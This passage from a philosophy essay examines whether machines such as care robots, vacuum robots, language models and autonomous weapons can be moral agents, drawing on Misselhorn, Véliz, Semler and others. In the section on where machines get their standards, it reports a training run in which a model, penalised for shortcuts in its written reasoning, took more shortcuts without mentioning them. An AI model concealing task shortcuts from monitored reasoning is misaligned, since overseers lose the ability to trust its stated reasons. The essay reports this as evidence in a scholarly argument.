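The vacuum robot is harder to classify than it looks. If its module only contains a reflex to swerve round small red objects, it resembles the aircraft alarm, and Moor would call it an implicit ethical agent. To be a functional moral agent, it has to represent the ladybird as a living thing and give its life some weight against a clean floor. The prototype's optional kill button for spiders doesn't show which kind of agent the robot is, because the button could change how much a spider's life counts or just switch off a reflex, and an observer would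 see the same behaviour in both cases.

### Where the machine gets its standards

For the language model, the answer depends on how it acquired its moral standards. Misselhorn distinguishes three ways of giving a machine such standards. In top-down design, programmers write principles into the software and the system applies them to cases. For instance, if the principle is that actions with a certain feature are wrong, and an action has that feature, the system infers that the action is wrong.

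Michael Anderson, Susan Leigh Anderson and Chris Armen designed Jeremy, a top-down system named after the utilitarian Jeremy Bentham. It gives advice but doesn't act. The user rates how pleasant an action would be for each person affected, from −2 to 2, and enters a probability of 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8. Suppose a loud party would very probably be very pleasant for the host and has a medium chance of being unpleasant for a neighbour. A simple way to combine these ratings is 0.8 × 2 + 0.5 × (−1) = 1.1, which Jeremy would compare with the result for staying in. The calculation is easy to follow, but Misselhorn notes that the host supplies the numbers and may well underestimate the neighbour's annoyance.

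Top-down systems have deeper problems too. The consequences of an action go on indefinitely, so a utilitarian program has to stop counting somewhere. Systems based on duties may need forms of logic in which no procedure is guaranteed to reach an answer. Almost any new fact could turn out to matter morally, and it is hard to write rules that pick out the relevant ones in advance. Misselhorn doesn't think this rules out top-down systems, because a machine that works in one narrow field can manage with principles for that field.

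Bottom-up design starts from cases. Developers might train a neural network on human moral judgements so that it extends the pattern to new situations, or imitate evolution or the way children grow into a moral community. This fits moral particularism, the view that morality doesn't consist in applying strict principles. Hybrid design combines top-down and bottom-up design. The developers fix a framework of values and the system learns how to apply it in context, as in Misselhorn's elder-care proposal.

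In 2022, Misselhorn concluded that bottom-up systems should stay in narrowly confined and strictly controlled laboratory conditions, because it is difficult to tell when such a system has learned to be moral, how it will develop, or how it reached a particular decision. In 2024, Misselhorn took a milder position, citing these difficulties as a reason to doubt that purely bottom-up methods suit care.

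Widely used AI systems now learn much of their behaviour from data. Language models, which learn from enormous amounts of human writing, are the clearest example. Developers then train these models further towards the conduct they want, in some cases using written principles, so one could call the result a hybrid. It differs from the hybrid Misselhorn had in mind, because her care system keeps its user's values in a profile that people can consult. In a language model, the principles affect a vast number of numerical weights, and no single weight represents a value such as privacy.

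A language-model agent, which can use tools and carry out tasks as well as converse, does very well on Moor's preferred test. It can discuss a moral problem in almost any field and justify its answer, often persuasively. Floridi and Sanders would have to choose a level of abstraction. The agent doesn't adapt at a level where we observe only the model's weights, if these stay fixed after training. It does seem to adapt at the level of a conversation, where a user's correction changes how it handles the next request.

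Language models challenge Misselhorn's view that functional moral agents are limited to narrow domains. In 2024 Misselhorn listed general moral problem-solving, along with consciousness and free will, among the features of full moral agents. Language models seem to have much of that generality without consciousness or free will.

Generality doesn't make the model a moral agent in her sense, however, because its decisions would also have to come from moral reasons. Its explanations are poor evidence that they do. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. These were shortcuts in tasks, not moral choices, and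 the result comes from one faulty run. But it shows that training can change the reasons a model states without a matching change in what it does, which is a serious problem for a test that relies on justifications.

People also give reasons other than the ones they acted on, and nobody concludes that they never act for reasons. So the Google result doesn't show that language models lack moral reasons in Misselhorn's sense. To find out whether they do, researchers would have to test a language model the way a technician can test the care system, by finding whatever inside it represents a user's privacy, altering it, and seeing whether the model's actions change or only its explanations.

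## Can there be moral agency without consciousness, deliberation or responsibility?

The German philosopher Christian Neuhäuser objects to Misselhorn by name in a 2015 chapter of a volume she edited. Several other arguments apply to her account but were not written about it. Janina Loh was discussing Wallach and Allen, Carissa Véliz argues against Floridi and Sanders among others, and Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser were writing about autonomous weapons. Misselhorn requires more of a moral agent than Floridi and Sanders do, so an argument that succeeds against them may not succeed against her.

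### Deliberation

Misselhorn held in 2013 that acting for moral reasons is enough for moral agency. On this view, small children and animals that act out of sympathy are moral agents, and robots could be too. Neuhäuser thinks this neglects how much reasonable people disagree about moral reasons. For example, two carers may disagree about whether to wake a patient for her medicine, and a moral consideration may support each view. According to Neuhäuser, a moral agent must be able to deal with such disagreement by deliberating about the moral value of its reasons. An agent that can't do this acts only for reasons that happen to be in line with morality, not for moral reasons.

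That last step is too quick. Kant's prudent merchant would cheat if cheating paid, so his reason only happens to be in line with morality. But when a four-year-old gives her crying brother her teddy bear, his sadness both makes the act kind and is why she does it. Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn deliberates and wrongly concludes that he ought to turn in Jim, who has escaped from slavery, but he can't bring himself to do it. Many readers think Huck acts well and for a good reason, though he couldn't defend that reason to anyone who disagreed.

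The example of the four-year-old gives Misselhorn less support than it seems to, though, because her later work requires a moral agent to recognise the morally relevant features of a situation "as such". If this means that the girl must think of her brother's sadness as *morally* important, she may well fail, and so does a care robot that merely compares two weights. If she only has to respond to the sadness itself, and not to something that happens to go with it, both can meet the requirement. Misselhorn's account of machines seems to need this second, less demanding reading, but she doesn't clearly say that she intends it.

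Misselhorn's answer to moral disagreement is that people should deliberate beforehand and the machine should apply the result. A care or household robot that affects only its user should follow that user's values. A driverless car affects other people's vital interests, so the law should settle how it behaves. She points out that most Germans accept their country's abortion law without agreeing with all of it. Neuhäuser is right that a machine of this kind lacks something important, since it can't tell a good objection from a bad one. That is a strong reason to keep people in charge of it, but the considerations it acts on may still be moral ones.

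Loh has a related doubt about Wallach and Allen's functional morality. People have desires about their own desires, including what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt calls second-order volitions. A smoker may want a cigarette, for example, but also want the craving not to determine what they do. Loh finds it hard to imagine how a machine could develop a functional equivalent. Stephen Darwall distinguishes four kinds of autonomy, and Loh allows that machines may have equivalents of two: acting on the weightiest reasons, and behaving in ways that outside factors don't fully determine. Loh thinks the other two, choosing one's own ultimate ends and reflecting on one's principles, will probably remain human for a long time.

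As a crude equivalent, a care system could have a rule that lowers the weight it gives to health whenever its user has overridden ten health alerts in a row. One of the system's states would then govern how much influence another has. But the system would have no way to assess whether ten was the right number, and a further rule for assessing that would raise the same problem. So Loh has a point, but Misselhorn can accept it, because she also reserves critical reflection for full moral agents.

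### Consciousness

Philosophers of mind use the word "zombie" for an imaginary being that is physically identical to a person and behaves just like one, but has no experiences. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, argues that algorithms are something like zombies in the moral sphere. They help to decide who gets a job or goes to prison, and they feel nothing. Her case against calling them moral agents runs roughly as follows:

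1. A moral agent must be able to respond to moral reasons.
2. A consideration is a reason for an agent only if it matters to that agent.
3. Nothing matters to a being that can't feel.
4. An algorithm that can't feel is therefore not a moral agent.

Suppose a robot sees someone struggling with heavy shopping and offers to carry it. Véliz holds that the person's struggle is an instruction to the robot, not a reason, because the robot has no desires and no idea what aching arms feel like. Similarly, if someone asks a zombie, which has never felt pain, to stop stepping on her foot because it hurts, it is unclear whether the zombie steps back for that reason.

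Misselhorn generally replies that arguments from consciousness rule out only full moral agency. This reply isn't enough against Véliz, who claims that Moor's explicit and full ethical agents are the same category. If Véliz is right, there is no category between alarms and persons for functional moral agents to belong to.

Both sides appeal to Hume, and much depends on what one takes from him. Misselhorn takes the idea that a reason combines a belief with a pro-attitude, while Véliz takes the idea that beliefs alone don't move us to act morally and that we need passions, which she understands as felt. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, points out that the popular Humean view today defines a desire by its role in producing action together with a belief. In one of Semler's examples, a teacher wants a marker so that she can write on the whiteboard, and she needn't feel anything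 in particular to want it.

Semler makes the same case for three other capacities that moral agency seems to require: having moral concepts, responding to moral reasons and understanding morality. A being that had never felt pain could still know that those in pain want it to stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain changes what people do. We also don't need to know what a creature's suffering is like to understand why it matters. For example, we can see that it is wrong to hurt an octopus even though we can't imagine being one.

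Véliz can answer the octopus example, because she doesn't think we must have felt every kind of pain. She thinks we need only some sense of what pleasure and pain are like, and everyone who worries about octopuses has that. Semler concedes that no existing being has moral understanding without consciousness, so the claim that one could is partly speculative. The article ends by putting the burden on defenders of the consciousness requirement to explain why a little first-hand experience is decisive.

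Semler is convincing about desire and less so about understanding. That is enough for Misselhorn, who never claimed that her machines understand morality the way people do. But Semler is an awkward ally for her, because Semler's standard for moral agency is much higher than Misselhorn's and excludes toddlers, animals and simple chatbots. It would presumably also exclude a vacuum robot that spares ladybirds.

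Véliz also doubts that anyone can write morality down as a set of rules. A machine told not to make people cry, as a stand-in for not making them suffer, would refuse to vaccinate children. An exception for vaccinations would help only until the next unforeseen case. This familiar weakness of top-down design has little to do with consciousness, and it applies less clearly to systems that learn from examples.

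Purves, Jenkins and Strawser likewise argue in their 2015 paper that moral judgement doesn't reduce to rules. In their better-known argument, they grant that autonomous weapons might one day decide as well as human soldiers do, but claim that deploying them would still be wrong in one respect, because the weapons couldn't act for the right reasons. They compare such a weapon to a sociopathic soldier who may hit only legitimate targets but is unmoved by moral reasons. Most of us would be uneasy about an army that recruited such people as a matter of policy. They treat the weapons' inability to act for the right reasons as a real moral objection to using them, but one that other considerations could outweigh, for instance if the machines made far fewer mistakes.

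Real armies don't consist of soldiers with ideal motives. *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) therefore argues that a machine that can't act for the wrong reason may be morally preferable to soldiers who will probably, but not certainly, act for the right one.

Misselhorn would have to object to an earlier step in the argument. Purves and his co-authors reject the assumption that intelligent machines will have beliefs, desires and values even in an inverted-commas sense, and her quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires are more or less beliefs and desires in that sense. They say that taking something as a reason requires an attitude, such as a belief about what counts in favour of an action, and that a machine can't have one. A functionalist will reply that a machine can have a state that plays the same role. The sociopath doesn't settle this, because moral considerations play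 no such role in him. The right comparison would be a soldier who spares civilians *because* they are civilians and feels nothing about it. He would be chilling, but it would be odd to say that he had no moral reason for sparing them.

These arguments show that a functional moral agent can't care about anyone. Whether that stops it from being a moral agent depends partly on how we define the term. According to Véliz, being a moral agent just means being responsible for one's moral actions, which Misselhorn denies.

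### Responsibility

In *Roboterethik*, a 2019 policy paper for the Konrad Adenauer Foundation, Misselhorn gives four criteria for moral responsibility. People are responsible for an action only if they did it of their own free will, it wouldn't have happened without them, they intended it or at least accepted its consequences, and they knew those consequences or could have found them out with reasonable effort. She says that machines have no free will and that ascribing intention and knowledge to them is also problematic. She adds that they lack consciousness, and she thinks that separating moral agency from responsibility has fundamental ethical consequences.

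Misselhorn accepts states that merely function as beliefs and desires as sufficient for agency, but she requires genuine mental states for responsibility. A care system might decide not to alert the relatives, so that help comes too late. Without the system's decision, the delay wouldn't have happened. The system had a quasi-belief about the risk, and it waited because of the weight it gives to privacy. Why isn't this quasi-knowledge and a quasi-intention, and why don't they add up to quasi-responsibility?

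Free will doesn't obviously distinguish humans from machines. Anyone who accepts Misselhorn's 2013 compatibilist view of agency could take a similar view of freedom, and machines might then have a functional equivalent of free will too.

Misselhorn has to resist both Véliz and Semler, who tie moral agency to responsibility. Véliz concludes that machines have neither, but Semler thinks that a nonconscious agent could have both. If such an agent helps a stranger because that is right, Semler thinks it deserves credit, even if praise can't make it happy.

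Her best evidence is again the child. We say that a four-year-old hit her brother because she was angry, or comforted him because he was sad, but we don't hold her responsible as we would an adult. So we already distinguish acting for a reason from being responsible for the act. The child can't yet step back from her reasons, consider objections to them and change her mind, and neither can Misselhorn's machines. This inability seems a better ground for denying them responsibility than the lack of "real" intentionality, because it explains why responsibility should require more than agency does. But it also makes the denial less permanent, since a machine that could examine and revise its own values would no longer face this particular obstacle, even if it felt nothing.

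Misselhorn could then appeal to the idea that responsibility is a relationship. She distinguishes trust from reliance. People feel betrayed when a friend lets them down, but only disappointed when a machine does, because trust presupposes that the other party is responsible. She also considers a Kantian view on which morality is a practice between beings who set their own ends and can make claims on each other. A functional agent can't take part in this practice. That would explain why nobody should blame it, but one might then doubt whether it should be called a moral agent.

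Writers disagree about whether blaming machines would be pointless. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that military robots are certain to make mistakes, and that useful ones should therefore be able to interpret and respond to human expressions of blame. Véliz calls punishing a robot "mere staging", because being locked in a cell is no punishment for something that doesn't value freedom. They may be talking about different things. A robot could well use an angry voice as evidence that it had done something wrong, but this would be correction, and nobody would need to think the robot deserved the anger.

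### The responsibility gap

If machines act but can't be responsible, it may turn out that nobody is. Robert Sparrow, an Australian philosopher, made this argument about autonomous weapons in 2007. Misselhorn credits him with the term "responsibility gap", though Andreas Matthias had used it in 2004. In her version of the argument, a gap opens when a weapon breaks the rules of war and three things are true:

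- nobody intentionally programmed it to do so;
- nobody could have foreseen that it would;
- nobody had control over it once the operation had started.

The obvious remedy is to make somebody accept responsibility in advance, and the roboticist Ronald Arkin designed a "responsibility advisor" to do this. Before a mission, it notifies the operators that they are morally responsible and prompts them to confirm this with their name and duty number. Any one person can stop the machine from killing, but it takes two people to order a killing that the system has ruled out.

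Misselhorn doubts that responsibility can be transferred at the push of a button. Hardly anyone can watch a screen for hours and then intervene within seconds. Operators often depend on the machine for their information, so they may have no rational basis for doubting it, and they know it has passed various quality checks. It also seems unfair for them to bear full responsibility when the programmers' algorithms were decisive. She thinks the responsibility gap can arise even where a human makes every decision, if the human knows only what the system reports. This argument is persuasive and applies far beyond war, since a night nurse who supervises forty care systems is in a similar position.

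Misselhorn's own main argument against autonomous weapons is that there is no moral duty to kill in war; killing is at most permitted. When an act is merely permitted, somebody has to decide whether to do it and answer for that decision. Arkin seems to think that military necessity can turn the permission into a duty. Misselhorn objects that he recognises five degrees of necessity, while duties are strict and can't come in degrees.

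This objection does not fully support her conclusion. Many philosophers hold that duties can be more or less weighty, and a system like EthEl works by weighing them. Permission alone cannot explain why a human must decide either, since a vacuum robot's route around the sofa is also merely permitted, and people do not mind leaving that choice to the robot. The main reason for requiring a human decision must be the gravity of killing.

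Misselhorn draws three guidelines from all this:

1. Moral machines should promote human autonomy and not interfere with it. (Here "autonomy" means people's self-determination, not operating without outside control.)
2. Machines should not make decisions about the life and death of humans.
3. Humans must always take responsibility in a substantial sense.

Misselhorn applies the second guideline to driverless cars as well as weapons. To minimise harm in unavoidable crashes, programmers would have to specify in advance whom the car should hit, which she finds uncomfortably similar to defining targets. In 2006, Germany's Constitutional Court ruled that the state may not shoot down a hijacked airliner with innocent passengers on board, even to save people on the ground. She thinks this ruling at least appears to conflict with any duty to minimise harm by deliberately killing innocent people.

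Misselhorn gives care robots as an example of an acceptable use, but they don't fit the second guideline as neatly as she suggests. A system that waits before calling for help may be making a decision on which someone's life depends. She presumably means to exclude decisions to kill or to choose who dies, not every decision that could prove fatal. The third guideline, which requires meaningful human control, is harder to satisfy. A signature on a form clearly isn't enough, and Misselhorn herself calls defining such control one of the greatest challenges of machine ethics.

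### Should we keep the word for humans?

Some German-language critics object to calling machines moral agents. Fritz and Brandt (2019), in *Verteilte Moral in Zeiten von KI?*, use the Volkswagen diesel scandal as their test case. A control unit detected when a car was undergoing an official emissions test and cleaned the exhaust properly only during the test. They argue that calling such a device a moral agent makes it harder to find out which suppliers, managers and officials were to blame. They also think the term matters because philosophers and theologians have long regarded moral agency as distinctively human.

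In *Moral agency without responsibility?*, they and two co-authors extend the point to machine learning. One of their examples is an Amazon recruiting system that marked down applications containing the word "women's". They list eight candidates for responsibility when such a system does harm: the system itself, its users, the managers, the organisation, the data scientists, the people who supplied the training data, the software engineers and the developers of the underlying algorithms. They recommend keeping "agent" and "moral agent" for humans and describing what computers do in other terms.

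Their targets are Floridi, Deborah Johnson and the Dutch philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek. The diesel example doesn't count against Misselhorn's account, because nothing in the control unit represented clean air or honesty. She also agrees that only people are responsible, and says so whenever she uses the term. But readers may not remember the qualification. Véliz quotes the roboticist Noel Sharkey, who calls such terms "linguistic Trojan horses" because they bring in related human concepts that don't apply to the machine. Misselhorn similarly concedes that talk of artificial morality could make people accept machines they ought to watch critically. Whether the term has this effect is an empirical question, and the critics mostly offer examples rather than evidence.

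Karsten Weber goes further and calls machine ethics itself senseless. That would follow if the field had to assume that machines are moral agents, but whether they can be is one of its questions, so there would be something to study even if they cannot. Sparrow (2021) now rejects the practical project as well, arguing in *Why machines cannot be moral* that anyone who wants to build ethics into machines has misunderstood what ethics is.

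In 2020, the philosophers Dorna Behdadi and Christian Munthe proposed that we stop arguing about what moral agency requires and whether machines have it, and instead ask how far we *should* include machines in practices where we normally assume that everyone involved is a responsible moral agent. Neuhäuser's view fits this approach well, since he thinks robots can belong to groups that bear responsibility, such as a hospital team, without being moral agents themselves. Much of what Misselhorn says about weapons and care also addresses this question directly, and one could accept her three guidelines without her theory of quasi-beliefs.

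The older question is hard to set aside, though. Véliz points out that people ask whether machines are moral agents because, if they aren't, someone else has to answer for what they do. A hospital deciding whether to let a care system send or withhold alerts by itself will also want to know whether the system weighs the patient's values or is just a timer.
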